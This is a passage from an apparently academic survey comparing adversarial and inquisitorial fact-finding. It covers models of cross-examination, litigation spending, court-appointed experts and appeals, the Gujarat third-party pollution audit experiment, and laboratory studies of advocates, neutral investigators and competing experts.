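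### What cross-examination adds

In common-law trials, a party can also attack its opponent's evidence by questioning the witness. The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", but warned that it could also make the truth look like a lie. Fluet and Lanzi model both possibilities. They again assume hard evidence, and the questioning is meant to reveal whether a witness has withheld any.

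In their numerical example, the plaintiff and the defendant are equally likely to be in the right. There is always one piece of suggestive evidence, which favours the party in the right 70 percent of the time. In half of all cases there is also a conclusive piece. A party that searches successfully finds all the evidence. The plaintiff bears the burden of proof, so he wins if he shows favourable suggestive evidence and the defendant does not rebut it. But he may be hiding conclusive evidence that would have lost him the case.

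The defendant's lawyer can question him about this, but no line of questioning is completely reliable. Tougher questions catch more plaintiffs who are hiding something, but they also make more of the honest ones look dishonest. The lawyer wants as many plaintiffs as possible to fail the questioning, so he makes it as tough as he can without making failure meaningless to the arbitrator.

| Procedure | Plaintiff finds the evidence | Defendant finds the evidence | Honest plaintiffs who fail | Dishonest plaintiffs who fail | Correct decisions |
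|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cross-examination | 85.6% | 50.3% | – | – | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only | 79.4% | 30.8% | 44.0% | 84.9% | 73.7% |
| Cross-examination and redirect | 84.4% | 41.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 77.4% |

Cross-examination on its own makes decisions worse, although it exposes most of the plaintiffs who are hiding something. Of 1,000 plaintiffs who show only the suggestive evidence and meet no contrary evidence, about 580 are in the right at the search efforts in the second row. Cross-examination makes 510 of them lose, including 255 who deserved to win. The lawyer pushes the questioning until a plaintiff who fails it is as likely to be right as wrong, so the arbitrator makes one new mistake for every mistake corrected.

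The damage comes from both sides having less reason to search for evidence. Good evidence is less likely to win the case for the plaintiff, and the defendant's lawyer may defeat the plaintiff without any contrary evidence. The defendant also stops submitting suggestive evidence in his own favour, because he wins anyway if nobody proves anything, and testifying would only expose him to questions.

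Common-law trials also allow redirect examination, in which the witness's own lawyer asks further questions to counter the cross-examination. If the defendant's lawyer has asked a misleading question, the plaintiff's lawyer can expose it with a follow-up. The defendant's lawyer anticipates this and asks only questions whose results will survive redirect. At the search efforts in the third row, examination makes about 123 of every 1,000 such plaintiffs lose, and 94 of those 123 deserve to lose.

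Even so, both parties search less for evidence than they would without examination, and the reduced search can outweigh the benefit of examination. Fluet and Lanzi give a second example in which the available questions more often suggest that the plaintiff is hiding something. Cross-examination and redirect together then produce 76.0 percent correct decisions, slightly fewer than the 76.8 percent without questioning. Cross-examination alone produces 71.7 percent. An arbitrator who could see all the evidence would be right 85 percent of the time, so questioning recovers little of the accuracy lost to the parties' selective reporting and failed searches.

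Combining cross-examination with redirect has the same result as letting the arbitrator ask the questions, if the arbitrator can ask equally good ones. An adversarial hearing could therefore use a neutral questioner without changing who searches for evidence. Participants in the American debate over campus sexual assault hearings proposed a similar procedure. The accused would submit questions, and a neutral examiner would choose the ones most likely to clarify the case.

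### Spending that cancels out

A contest may be wasteful even when it reaches the right decision. The economist Gordon Tullock criticized adversarial procedure for this waste in *On the Efficient Organization of Trials* (1975) and *Trials on Trials* (1980). Emons and Fluet summarize his complaint as unnecessary duplication and costly overproduction of misleading information. Parisi treats litigation as a rent-seeking contest, in which people spend money to win a prize that their spending does not increase.

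A small example shows how the efforts can cancel. Suppose a plaintiff and a defendant are fighting over 100, and the plaintiff has the better case. If they spend equal amounts, he wins 70 percent of the time. If they spend P and D, his chance of winning is

0.7P/(0.7P + 0.3D).

Each side does best to spend 21, because at that point spending another 1 would raise its chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth 1. The plaintiff wins 70 percent of the time, the same as if both sides had spent 1. Together they spend 42 fighting over 100, and 40 of that does not affect the result. Neither side gains by cutting back alone, because if the plaintiff spent only 1 while the defendant spent 21, the plaintiff's chance would fall to 10 percent.

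Giving some weight to evidence the court has gathered itself, as in Parisi's mixed procedures, reduces this waste. Suppose half the decision depends on the court's own inquiry, which also has a 70 percent chance of favouring the plaintiff. The parties then compete for half as much, and each spends 10.5. The plaintiff's overall chance is still 70 percent, and the parties save 21 between them, so the change is worthwhile if the inquiry costs less than 21.

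The formula assumes that spending affects who wins but never helps the court understand the case. This is the argument's weak point, since parties who search harder may find evidence that makes the decision more accurate. Emons and Fluet object that such contests treat the decision as a mechanical result of what each side spends, whereas their own arbiter understands why the parties exaggerate. But even an arbiter who fully understands the parties' motives does not end the waste. In Vaccari's example, the parties to the closest disputes spend as much on lies as winning is worth, and the regulator still does no better than a coin toss.

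Deffains and Demougin (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that the adversarial rule is cheaper for a given level of justice, but that it makes the search for evidence depend on private wealth. Tullock's criticism therefore does not settle the question of cost, but a comparison at a given level of justice is of little use for assessing a contest in which one side cannot afford to take part properly.

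Suppose the plaintiff in the same small contest has only 5 to spend. The defendant's best response is to spend about 22.5, and the plaintiff's chance of winning drops from 70 to 34 percent. Total spending also drops, from 42 to 27.5, so a court that looked only at costs would think the procedure had improved. A grant of 16 towards the plaintiff's case would bring each side's spending to 21 and restore his 70 percent chance, but total spending would return to 42.

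## What makes a neutral investigator search hard and report honestly

A neutral investigator would spare both sides the expense of a contest, and he has no reason to show only the evidence that suits him. But having no stake in the result also gives him less reason to work, and whoever hires him may give him a stake. Most of the models so far leave out these problems.

### Searching to be right and searching to win

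In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition*, Kim (2014) compares a judge who wants to be right and searches for evidence herself with advocates who each want to win and may conceal the evidence they find. Kim explains in the later paper on expert witnesses that both advocates in the 2014 model draw on the same source, so they would find the same evidence if both succeeded. In equilibrium, only one of them searches.

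A simplified example shows why an advocate searches harder than the judge. Suppose a product has a 60 percent chance of being safe, and a study of it would give the right answer 80 percent of the time. Obtaining the study with probability e costs 50e², so a 20 percent chance costs 2 and a 40 percent chance costs 8.

Without a study, the judge would approve the product. If a study finds danger, she bans the product. A study has a 32 percent chance of correctly finding danger, which prevents a mistaken approval, and a 12 percent chance of wrongly finding danger, which causes a mistaken ban. If she values a correct decision at 100, the study is worth 32 minus 12, or 20, to her, and she searches until she has a 20 percent chance of obtaining it. An objector who values a ban at 100 benefits from a finding of danger whether it is right or wrong. The study is worth 32 plus 12, or 44, to him, so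 he searches until his chance is 44 percent.

The objector will hide a study that finds the product safe, but this does no harm because the judge approves the product when she sees no evidence. She decides wrongly 31.2 percent of the time if she relies on him and 36 percent if she searches herself.

The judge could instead put the burden of proof on the maker and ban the product unless she sees a favourable study. The maker then searches even harder than the objector did and obtains the study 56 percent of the time, but the judge's error rate rises to 37.6 percent. Most of her mistakes are now bans on safe products whose makers found nothing. She would approve these products if she knew their makers had found nothing, but she cannot tell those makers from the ones hiding a bad result. When a maker presents no study, the chance that its product is safe falls to 48 percent, which in turn justifies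 the presumption against the maker.

Kim calls this weakness of the adversarial procedure its communication problem. Advocates search harder than a judge does, and their silence is also informative, so the adversarial procedure has some advantage. But where the communication problem is pronounced, a judge who searches for herself is more accurate, even though she has a weaker motive to search. An earlier version of the work, in the dissertation *Essays on communication games with multiple informants*, found fewer errors under the adversarial procedure and did not include this reservation.

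The judge in the example, however, reasonably stops searching when the extra effort would outweigh the gain in accuracy. Relying on the objector lowers her error rate by 4.8 percentage points, which is worth 4.8 to her, but he spends 7.7 more on the search than she would. His extra effort is worthwhile only if she undervalues being right, which is quite possible because she spends her own time on the search while other people suffer from her mistakes. If a mistake actually did 200 of harm, the objector's extra effort would be worthwhile.

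### Experts hired by the parties or by the court

The same difference in motive appears in Kim's comparison of experts hired by litigants with experts appointed by the court. In this comparison, each expert can find different evidence. In the earlier numerical example, each expert obtains a result 60 percent of the time, a result is right 80 percent of the time, and the defendant has a 60 percent chance of being in the right. If each litigant values winning at 100 and the court values a correct decision at 100, the first expert is worth 12 to the court and 26.4 to a plaintiff with the burden of proof. The defendant hires an expert only if the plaintiff does, because he needs one only to rebut the plaintiff's.

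| Cost of one expert | Experts the court appoints | Court's error rate | Experts the litigants hire | Error rate with litigants' experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 26.4 | None | 40% | None | 40% |
| 12 to 26.4 | None | 40% | One | 28% |
| About 6 to 12 | One | 28% | One | 28% |
| Below about 6 | Two | 22% | Two | 26.8% |

Letting the litigants hire experts is more accurate only when an expert costs between 12 and 26.4, and having the court appoint them is more accurate only when an expert costs less than about 6. Between about 6 and 12, each procedure uses one expert and they are equally accurate. The plaintiff hides a result that favours the defendant, but the court would rule for the defendant even without seeing it.

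One way to get a court to search harder is to make the litigants pay for the search. Kim points out that if the court ignores their costs, it will always consult both experts, which makes its decisions more accurate but may cost the litigants more than the accuracy is worth. Kim and Yoon (2019), in *Adversarial Bias and Court-Appointed Experts in Litigation*, find that a judge who consults a court-appointed expert makes fewer mistakes, but that litigants respond by hiring biased experts more often.

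Paying the judge for results can also cause problems. Nakao and Tsumagari (2012), in *The Inquisitor Judge's Trilemma*, study a judge in a criminal case who has three tasks. They find that rewarding her for doing one task better can lead her to do one or both of the others worse.

### Appeals against a dishonest decision

Hard work is not enough if the decision maker is willing to rule against the evidence, perhaps because of a bribe or a political loyalty. Dewatripont and Tirole's second argument for advocates addresses this danger. According to the summary in *Decision Rules and Information Provision* (Iossa and Palumbo, 2002), two advocates check abusive decisions in both directions, because each has a reason to contest an abuse that hurts her own cause. Dewatripont and Tirole's single investigator, who is paid for changing the status quo, has no reason to complain about a change in the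 wrong direction.

Iossa and Palumbo ask who should supply the evidence when the affected parties can appeal under either procedure. One of two parties is in the right, and each search finds proof of this with some probability. Under one procedure, an honest investigator makes two searches and reports everything. Under the other, each party makes one search and hides any proof that helps its opponent. The decision maker can tell who is right even without proof, but some decision makers prefer to rule for the wrong side and can do so only when nobody has produced proof.

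Suppose each search succeeds 60 percent of the time and one decision maker in five is dishonest. The investigator finds no proof in 16 of every 100 cases, so dishonest decision makers rule wrongly in 3.2 of them. If the parties supply the evidence, the decision maker sees no proof in 40 cases, because the side in the wrong never reveals any. Wrong rulings rise to 8 in 100, so without appeals the investigator is clearly better.

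An appeal starts a new search for evidence, which is more likely to succeed if somebody found proof the first time. Suppose a party found no evidence, saw none from its opponent and lost. If dishonest decision makers always rule for the wrong side, there is a 38 percent chance that the ruling was wrong and a 23 percent chance that the opponent is hiding proof of this. If the honest investigator had searched instead, the chance of a wrong ruling would be only 20 percent, and the file would contain no proof to find. The losing party therefore has more reason to appeal when the parties search for evidence than when an investigator does, and a dishonest decision maker has more reason to fear an appeal.

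Even an investigator who sometimes conceals evidence does not give the losing party the same reason to appeal as an opponent who does so. The party knows that its opponent would hide only evidence that helped the party's case, but it cannot tell which side the investigator meant to help.

Uncovering hidden proof can at best make the parties' evidence as good as the investigator's. In 24 of the 40 cases without proof, the side in the wrong is hiding it. If appeals uncovered all of it, 16 cases without proof would remain, the same number as with the investigator. The parties do better only if the threat of an appeal also deters dishonest rulings in cases where there is nothing to find. This could well happen, because the decision maker does not know which parties are hiding proof.

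A legislature can also limit the decision maker's discretion by requiring a compromise whenever there is no proof. In the example without appeals, this rule would be better than trusting the decision maker if a wrong ruling did more than five times as much harm as the compromise. Iossa and Palumbo conclude that evidence should come from the parties when the decision maker has wide discretion, and from an impartial investigator when rules leave little room for abuse. They see this pattern in antitrust. The European Commission works within a more regulatory system and mostly investigates for itself, while American law leaves more to judicial interpretation and gives the parties more control over the facts.

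Iossa and Palumbo's later article, *Information Provision and Monitoring of the Decision-Maker*, confirms the case for having the parties supply the evidence when the decision maker has discretion. It finds that evidence from the parties leads to more efficient monitoring through appeals, and to less opportunism, than evidence from an independent investigator. Both papers assume that the losing party can afford to appeal and that the appeal body is honest.

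### Auditors paid by the polluter

Appeals discipline the decision-maker, but the investigator may already have slanted the report to please whoever hired him. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Auditors visit each plant three times a year, measure the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and send their report to the state pollution regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

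The existing scheme had strict rules. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while an honest audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements. The regulator trusted the reports so little that its review of them was mostly a formality.

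The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that appeared to need this kind of audit. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for new rules, which lasted two years and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges that never audited such plants made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings.
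- In the second year, the auditor's fee depended on how closely the original readings matched the repeated ones. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants still under the old rules. The auditors there had no warning, and the results did not affect their pay. The researchers could therefore measure how honestly auditors reported under the old system.

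The auditors' reports were not very honest. The auditors reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59 percent did. The auditors also put 73 percent of the plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the colleges found only 19 percent. For all pollutants together, the auditors reported that about 85 percent of readings met the standard, while the colleges found that 56 percent did.

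The new rules cut this 29-percentage-point gap by 23 points, or about four-fifths. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still put 39 percent of plants in the band just below the particle limit, compared with 14 percent in the repeated readings.

The plants also became cleaner. When the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants about six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, mainly because of cleaner wastewater. The fall in air pollution was small and statistically insignificant. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. As a result, the share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

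The size of the improvement depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings lowers the estimated reduction from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers argue against capping them because other samples from the same plants also showed very high pollution.

### Which part of the reform mattered

Every plant under the new rules got random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and repeated readings together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the effect. Duflo and colleagues say they had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubt that some parts would work alone. A plant that can still choose its auditor has a reason to look for a lenient one, even if a central pool pays the fee. Repeated readings give auditors only a weak reason to be accurate if a reputation for leniency still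 brings in business. Without repeated readings, a plant could pay a randomly assigned auditor on the side.

The accuracy bonus began a year later than the other new rules, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution under the new rules had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomize its timing, so the conclusion depends on nothing else having changed for these plants at the same time. Weaker evidence suggests that repeated readings mattered too. Auditors whose readings had recently been checked reported more accurately at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they began to expect checks there as well.

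The design makes it unlikely that the new rules simply attracted more honest auditors. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules. The difference within firms is less certain (p = 0.12) when the comparison also subtracts the repeated reading to allow for real differences in pollution. Many auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly once the client no longer chose and paid them and someone checked their work, although earlier writers had argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

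The results also cast doubt on contracts like the one meant to keep the aspartame pathologists independent of Searle, which paid for their work. Gujarat's auditors also had formal protections, which did little while the plants controlled the fees. But the pathologists had two safeguards the auditors lacked. A regulator with its own doubts was waiting for their report, and anyone could re-examine the slides.

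Duflo and colleagues point to similar problems with credit ratings, where the company that issues a bond often pays for its rating. They cite a comparison of an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

If auditors are assigned from a central pool, whoever controls the pool must be independent. In Gujarat the researchers raised the money and had no interest in protecting the plants. They also ran the lottery that assigned the auditors, as their later report, *Strengthening environmental audits improves reporting and reduces pollution* (2019), makes clear. But a regulator that had grown close to the industry could favour lenient auditors when it certified them, or ignore the repeated readings. The experiment also lasted only two years, which gave plants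 and auditors little time to find ways around the new rules.

### Stopping too early

It is sometimes reasonable for a lone investigator to settle on an explanation early and stop looking, though defenders of the adversarial procedure often worry about this. In Kim's model of expert witnesses, a court that is 60 percent confident in the defendant's case will pay up to 12 for an expert. If it is 75 percent confident, it will pay only about 3.5 each for two experts and will never hire just one. The plaintiff would still pay 21 for his first expert, because he wants to win however confident the court is.

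The court's confidence can also grow quickly during the search. If the court starts out 60 percent confident in the defendant's case and the first expert supports the defendant, its confidence rises to 86 percent. One contrary opinion would only bring that back to 60 percent, so the court would still rule for the defendant. If each expert costs 5, the court does best to stop after the first result.

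This reasoning goes wrong if the investigator is more confident than the evidence warrants. Suppose he is 90 percent sure that the defendant is right because the case resembles an earlier one, although only 60 percent would be justified. No single expert could change his mind, so he may rule without consulting anyone. He would then be wrong in 40 percent of such cases while expecting to be wrong in 10 percent. An opposing party would still have a reason to search but might need two contrary experts to persuade him, so letting the parties search helps less when the person who decides is overconfident.

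Audits in Gujarat provide some evidence that investigators skip the search when a convenient answer is available. Under the old rules, auditors reported very clean plants, as well as dirty ones, as barely meeting the pollution limit, even though this didn't benefit the clean plants. Duflo and colleagues suggest that this was cheaper than taking proper samples and documenting very low readings. But the auditors were probably saving money, and may not have believed the figures they reported.

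The pathologists who re-read the aspartame slides had some protection against a premature conclusion, because they did not know which animals had eaten the sweetener. Most investigators cannot work blind. To test whether an early belief cuts an investigator's search short, a researcher needs to control the facts the investigator finds. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* reports a laboratory experiment that did this. The experimenters regulated how much favourable information people acquired as they searched, and varied how far the facts favoured one party.

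## Experiments with human parties, investigators and judges

Allan Lind, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker report that experiment in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973). In it, 104 first-year law students played attorneys in a criminal case. Two friends, Adams and Zemp, had been gambling heavily together. They met at a tavern, where Zemp knocked Adams to the floor and threw something at him, and Adams stabbed Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass. The only question was whether Zemp's assault justified the stabbing.

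The students first bought facts about the case from the experimenters in five rounds, with each fact costing more points than the last, and then chose which facts to pass on to the judge. Half of the students were advocates, who believed that their pay depended partly on a verdict for their client. The others were neutral investigators, who were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision and that the result would not affect their pay. The experimenters also set the share of the facts a student found that would favour the student's side, at 25, 50 or 75 percent.

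### Searching harder from behind

When only 25 percent of the facts were favourable, advocates bought 26 facts on average and neutral investigators bought about 20. The difference was statistically significant only in this condition. When the facts were balanced, advocates bought 21 and neutral investigators 23. When 75 percent were favourable, advocates bought 18 and neutral investigators 23.

In the models of Dewatripont and Tirole and of Kim, advocates have a stronger motive to search than neutral investigators, whatever the early evidence looks like. Lind and colleagues found that advocates searched harder only when their evidence was poor. They suggest that a neutral investigator stops once she is confident about the case, while an advocate stops once she has enough favourable facts to hope for a win, which takes longer if such facts are rare.

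The neutral investigators did not obviously stop early when the evidence pointed one way. They bought an average of 21.6 facts when the facts were lopsided and 22.6 when they were balanced, although the researchers report no test of this difference. But the experiment did not vary whether the first facts were misleading, the case that worries critics of the lone investigator. The neutral investigators also searched about as hard as most advocates, even though they had no financial reason to do so. That effort may be easier to sustain in one laboratory session than in an investigation that lasts for years.

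### What reaches the judge

The advocates passed on almost nothing that hurt their clients, while the neutral investigators passed on nearly the same mixture of facts they had found. To see what a judge would receive from both attorneys, the researchers combined the students into pairs. Some pairs had two opposed advocates, some had two neutral investigators, and others had one of each. Lind and colleagues compare the mixed pairs to German criminal courts, where the defence counsel is more partisan than the prosecutor.

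The table shows the percentage of facts that favoured one party, A. In the mixed pairs, the advocate represents A.

| Facts found that favour A | Presented by two advocates | Presented by two neutral investigators | Presented by A's advocate and a neutral investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 64% | 75% | 88% |

The contest helped whichever party had the weaker evidence, and the difference in search effort is enough to explain this. When facing another advocate, an advocate with 25 percent favourable facts bought 27.5 facts, about 7 of them favourable. An opponent with 75 percent favourable facts bought 17, about 13 of them favourable. If both presented only their favourable facts, 35 percent of what the judge saw would support the weaker side, almost exactly as in the experiment. If they had bought equal numbers, the figure would have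 been 25 percent, because one-sided reporting cancels out when both sides search equally hard, as in Froeb and Kobayashi's coin-flipping model.

Lind and colleagues see the tilt as a safeguard for cases where the first facts found happen to be unrepresentative. The contest reduces the effect of those facts, while neutral investigators pass the error on to the judge. They acknowledge that when the facts found are representative, the contest makes a strong case look weaker than it is. A judge who sides with the majority of the facts would decide the same way at 36 percent as at 25 percent. The tilt could change the result if the judge demands overwhelming proof or sets damages in proportion to the evidence.

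The contest did not give the judge more information. The pairs presented an average of 18 to 20 different facts under every arrangement, with no reliable differences.

The experiment ended without a verdict, so it measured only the evidence. The students playing attorneys worked in separate cubicles and could not answer each other or question a witness. Some had no real opponent, because the researchers needed them only to believe that a particular kind of attorney was on the other side. The experiment therefore tested how they searched for and selected evidence, but it left out rebuttal, which is a large part of an opponent's role.

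### Taking a side without meaning to

To the researchers' surprise, advocates who faced another advocate passed on slightly more unfavourable facts than those who faced a neutral investigator. The students who did this also tended to overestimate how much of the evidence favoured them. Lind and colleagues suggest that these advocates wanted to win so much that they mistook some harmful facts for helpful ones.

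Law students seem to develop such a bias quickly. Spamann (2024) finds that they overestimate the strength of their assigned side's case after working on it for 40 minutes or less, and that a simple intervention does not correct this. He cites an earlier study in which Eigen and Listokin found the same bias at the end of a moot court competition, after students had spent a median of more than 30 hours on it. An advocate who overrates her case may stop searching too soon or reject a sensible settlement.

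Experts can also favour the side that hires them, although they are supposed to be less susceptible. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. All of them scored the offenders on two standard risk-assessment instruments. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores.

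The experts' belief that they were working for one side was enough to shift their scores. The researchers decided which side each expert would believe had hired him, so lawyers choosing experts who already agree with them cannot explain this result. The shift also didn't require a client who could punish an unwelcome finding, as the polluting plants in Gujarat could.

This matters for models that treat expert evidence as hard. *Adversarial Bias, Litigation, and the Daubert Test* (Kim 2016) assumes that a biased expert can hide a result but cannot change it. A party that bears the burden of proof then gains nothing from a biased expert, since the party loses without favourable evidence and the expert cannot create any. But if an expert's loyalty affects how he scores a file, he can, without lying, produce favourable evidence that a neutral colleague would not have found, and the party has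 a reason to prefer him.

Hearing experts from both sides may partly protect a court from their errors, because those errors run in opposite directions. If only one side can afford an expert, nothing offsets that expert's error.

### Facts known to one party and facts with a clue

Advocates in the 1973 experiment could buy whatever facts they wanted, but in many disputes someone already has the decisive fact and would rather not reveal it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, Block, Parker and colleagues (2000) found that the better procedure for bringing out such a fact depends on what the other party knows.

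The experiments compared two information structures. Under private information, only one party knows the damaging fact, and its opponent has no clues to it. Under correlated information, the opponent does not know the fact but has a related clue. The inquisitorial procedure uncovered the fact more often under private information, and the adversarial procedure did so more often under correlated information.

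A dispute over a drug can illustrate the difference between private and correlated information. Suppose a manufacturer has an unpublished trial in which patients on its drug had more heart attacks. In a case of private information, a patient who has had a heart attack sues, knowing nothing about the trial. In a case of correlated information, the patient's doctor has also noticed that several people had heart attacks within weeks of starting the drug. This does not prove that the drug was responsible, but it gives the patient's lawyer a reason to ask for trials that recorded heart problems in the first weeks of treatment.

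Suppose the trial is in one of 20 sets of records and the lawyer can examine 4. Without a clue, she has a 20 percent chance of finding it. If the doctor's observation narrows the search to 5 sets, her chance rises to 80 percent. A judge who conducts the inquiry without knowing what the doctor saw still has only a 20 percent chance.

This explains why the adversarial procedure succeeded with correlated information, since the person who holds the clue also has the motive to use it. It does not explain why the inquisitorial procedure did better with private information. Without a clue, the judge and the opponent start out equally ignorant, so the judge must have some other advantage. Perhaps a party is more reluctant to evade a question from the person who will decide the case.

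In practice, a party with a clue could also pass it to the judge, as German counsel do. A judge who used the parties' clues might do well under both information structures, but comparing the two procedures does not test a mixture of them.

The result fits Milgrom and Roberts's argument about well-informed opponents better than Shin's argument that a contest helps most when one party knows nearly everything. However, the benefit Shin describes comes from what can be inferred when a party stays silent, which a count of the facts revealed doesn't measure.

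### Judges who split the difference

Block and Parker looked for this benefit in the cases where the decisive facts had stayed hidden, and reported the results in a working paper, *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (2000), and a journal article, *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding* (2004). According to Shin, adversarial and inquisitorial decision makers should interpret such cases differently, but the decision makers in the experiments did not reason as he predicted. Those in the adversarial procedure were more inclined than those in the inquisitorial one to divide the amount at stake equally.

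Equal division can eliminate the adversarial procedure's advantage. In the earlier example, neither party presented anything about 40 of 100 products, and 35 of those 40 were dangerous. Suppose that each case is a dispute over 100 units of money, all of which should go to the maker if the product is safe and to the objector if it is dangerous. The table shows how much money goes to the wrong party in those 40 cases.

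| What the decision maker does when both sides are silent | Money that goes to the wrong party |
|---|---|
| Gives everything to the objector, as the odds suggest | 500 |
| Gives 70 to the objector and 30 to the maker | 1,400 |
| Gives each party 50 | 2,000 |

An investigator with a 0.6 chance of finding the proof also leaves 40 cases unresolved. If he divides the money equally in those cases, 2,000 goes to the wrong party, as in the contest. Equal division also rewards the maker of a dangerous product for keeping quiet, because the maker gets 50 if the truth stays hidden and nothing if it comes out.

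Block and Parker's experiment suggests that a decision maker without guidance may fail to draw the right inference from a party's silence, though it does not show that judges cannot learn to do so. A real court can often apply an established burden of proof instead of working out the odds itself. The case for the adversarial procedure then depends more heavily on someone having put that burden on the right party in advance.

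### Listening to experts who disagree

Falsification raises a different problem, because the decision maker may hear untrue claims. In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) tested how well people choose between two experts with opposite interests. Their 324 subjects, all enrolled in undergraduate classes, answered two-choice mathematics questions from a college admissions test. They had 60 seconds per question, gained 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one.

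A control group worked alone. In the other groups, the experimenters picked two students as experts for each question, showed them the correct answer and let each recommend either answer to the rest. One expert gained 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every one who answered wrongly. The other expert's payments were the reverse. With the usual 11 listeners, each expert could gain or lose up to $5.50 on a question. The listeners knew that the experts' interests were opposed, but not which expert gained from their correct answers.

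In theory, the listeners should have ignored both experts, because they could not tell which was helpful and which was deceptive. The experimenters then added fines for lying, checks on the experts' answers, or an exchange of reasons. When they checked an answer and found it false, they replaced it with the correct one before the listeners saw it.

In the next table, the middle column compares the experts with those who faced no extra rules, and the last column compares the listeners with students who worked alone. Both show changes in percentage points.

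| What the experts faced | Change in the chance that an expert tells the truth | Change in the chance that a listener answers correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Competition only | – | +14 (uncertain) |
| A $1 fine for lying | +41 | +51 |
| A $15 fine for lying | +44 | +56 |
| A 50% chance of a check, no fine | +5 (not significant) | +23 |
| A 50% chance of a check, with a $1 fine if caught | +41 | +46 |
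| A certain check, no fine | +22 (not significant) | +54 |
| Free exchange of reasons | −11 (not significant) | +44 |

The evidence that competition alone helps is weak. The interval around the estimated gain of 14 points just includes zero, and the listeners did not earn significantly more money than the control group. The gain came from questions on which both experts told the truth, where listeners were 37 points more likely to answer correctly, apparently because they assumed that opponents who agreed must be right. This assumption was usually correct, since both experts lied about the same question only twice. When the experts disagreed, listeners did about as well as they would have alone.

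However, Boudreau and McCubbins did not assign agreement at random. The deceptive expert may have told the truth mainly when a question looked too easy for a lie to work. The researchers adjusted for difficulty, but they could not observe what the expert was thinking.

A $1 fine made the experts tell the truth nearly as often as a $15 fine did, even though a deceptive expert could gain much more than $1 by misleading the whole group. This is hard to reconcile with a model in which people lie whenever they profit from it. The experts may have expected the listeners to get the answer right anyway, in which case they had little to gain from lying and would rather avoid the fine.

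The fines and checks also relied on an experimenter who already knew the answer. A court that could correct every false statement would not need the experts. Fines and occasional checks are more realistic, but they still require someone who can recognize a lie after the fact.

Two experts could each give up to three reasons for an answer and respond to the other's reasons, and listeners then read a transcript. One expert always told the truth and the other always lied, so the listeners never saw them agree. The listeners were still 44 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than students working alone, apparently because the reasons helped them work out the answer for themselves.

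That may be easier in mathematics than in most disputes, because a listener can follow a correct argument step by step. Kovera, in *Expert Evidence*, summarizes less encouraging experiments on scientific testimony. Cross-examination did not seem to make jurors better at noticing flawed methods. An opposing expert who pointed out the flaws made jurors more sceptical of expert evidence in general, but no better at telling good research from bad.

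The listener's ability also matters. *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) compared listeners with high and low mathematics scores. With competition alone between the experts, the weaker listeners made worse decisions than the stronger ones. Fines, checks and the exchange of reasons each closed this gap. But listeners who read the experts' reasons still did worse on hard questions than on easy ones, and fines and checks did not consistently remove that difference. Even the weakest listeners scored at about the 27th percentile on the admissions test and attended a large public university, so the results may not extend to people who cannot follow the argument at all.

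### How far the laboratory results carry

Most of these subjects were students playing for small sums, and some did not take the task seriously. Even when the experimenters guaranteed that both experts' answers would be correct, some listeners chose the other answer. Some subjects later told Boudreau and McCubbins that they had been bored, had made a mistake or had wanted to see what would happen. In an earlier experiment by Lupia and McCubbins, subjects who were paid to predict heads, whatever the coin showed, did so only 86 percent of the time. Small differences between procedures are therefore hard to interpret.

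In *Judicial Decision-Making*, a survey of the experimental evidence, Engel asks whether judges show the same biases as students and whether deciding for other people moderates those biases. Training may help a judge resist the urge to split the difference, but a judge with hundreds of cases may pay less attention to each than a student does to one.

The neutral investigators were also much simplified versions of real ones. In the 1973 experiment, they were neutral because the experimenter told them to be, and nobody offered them future contracts or threatened their careers. Their nearly perfect reporting shows how well investigators can report if the problem of keeping them neutral has already been solved.

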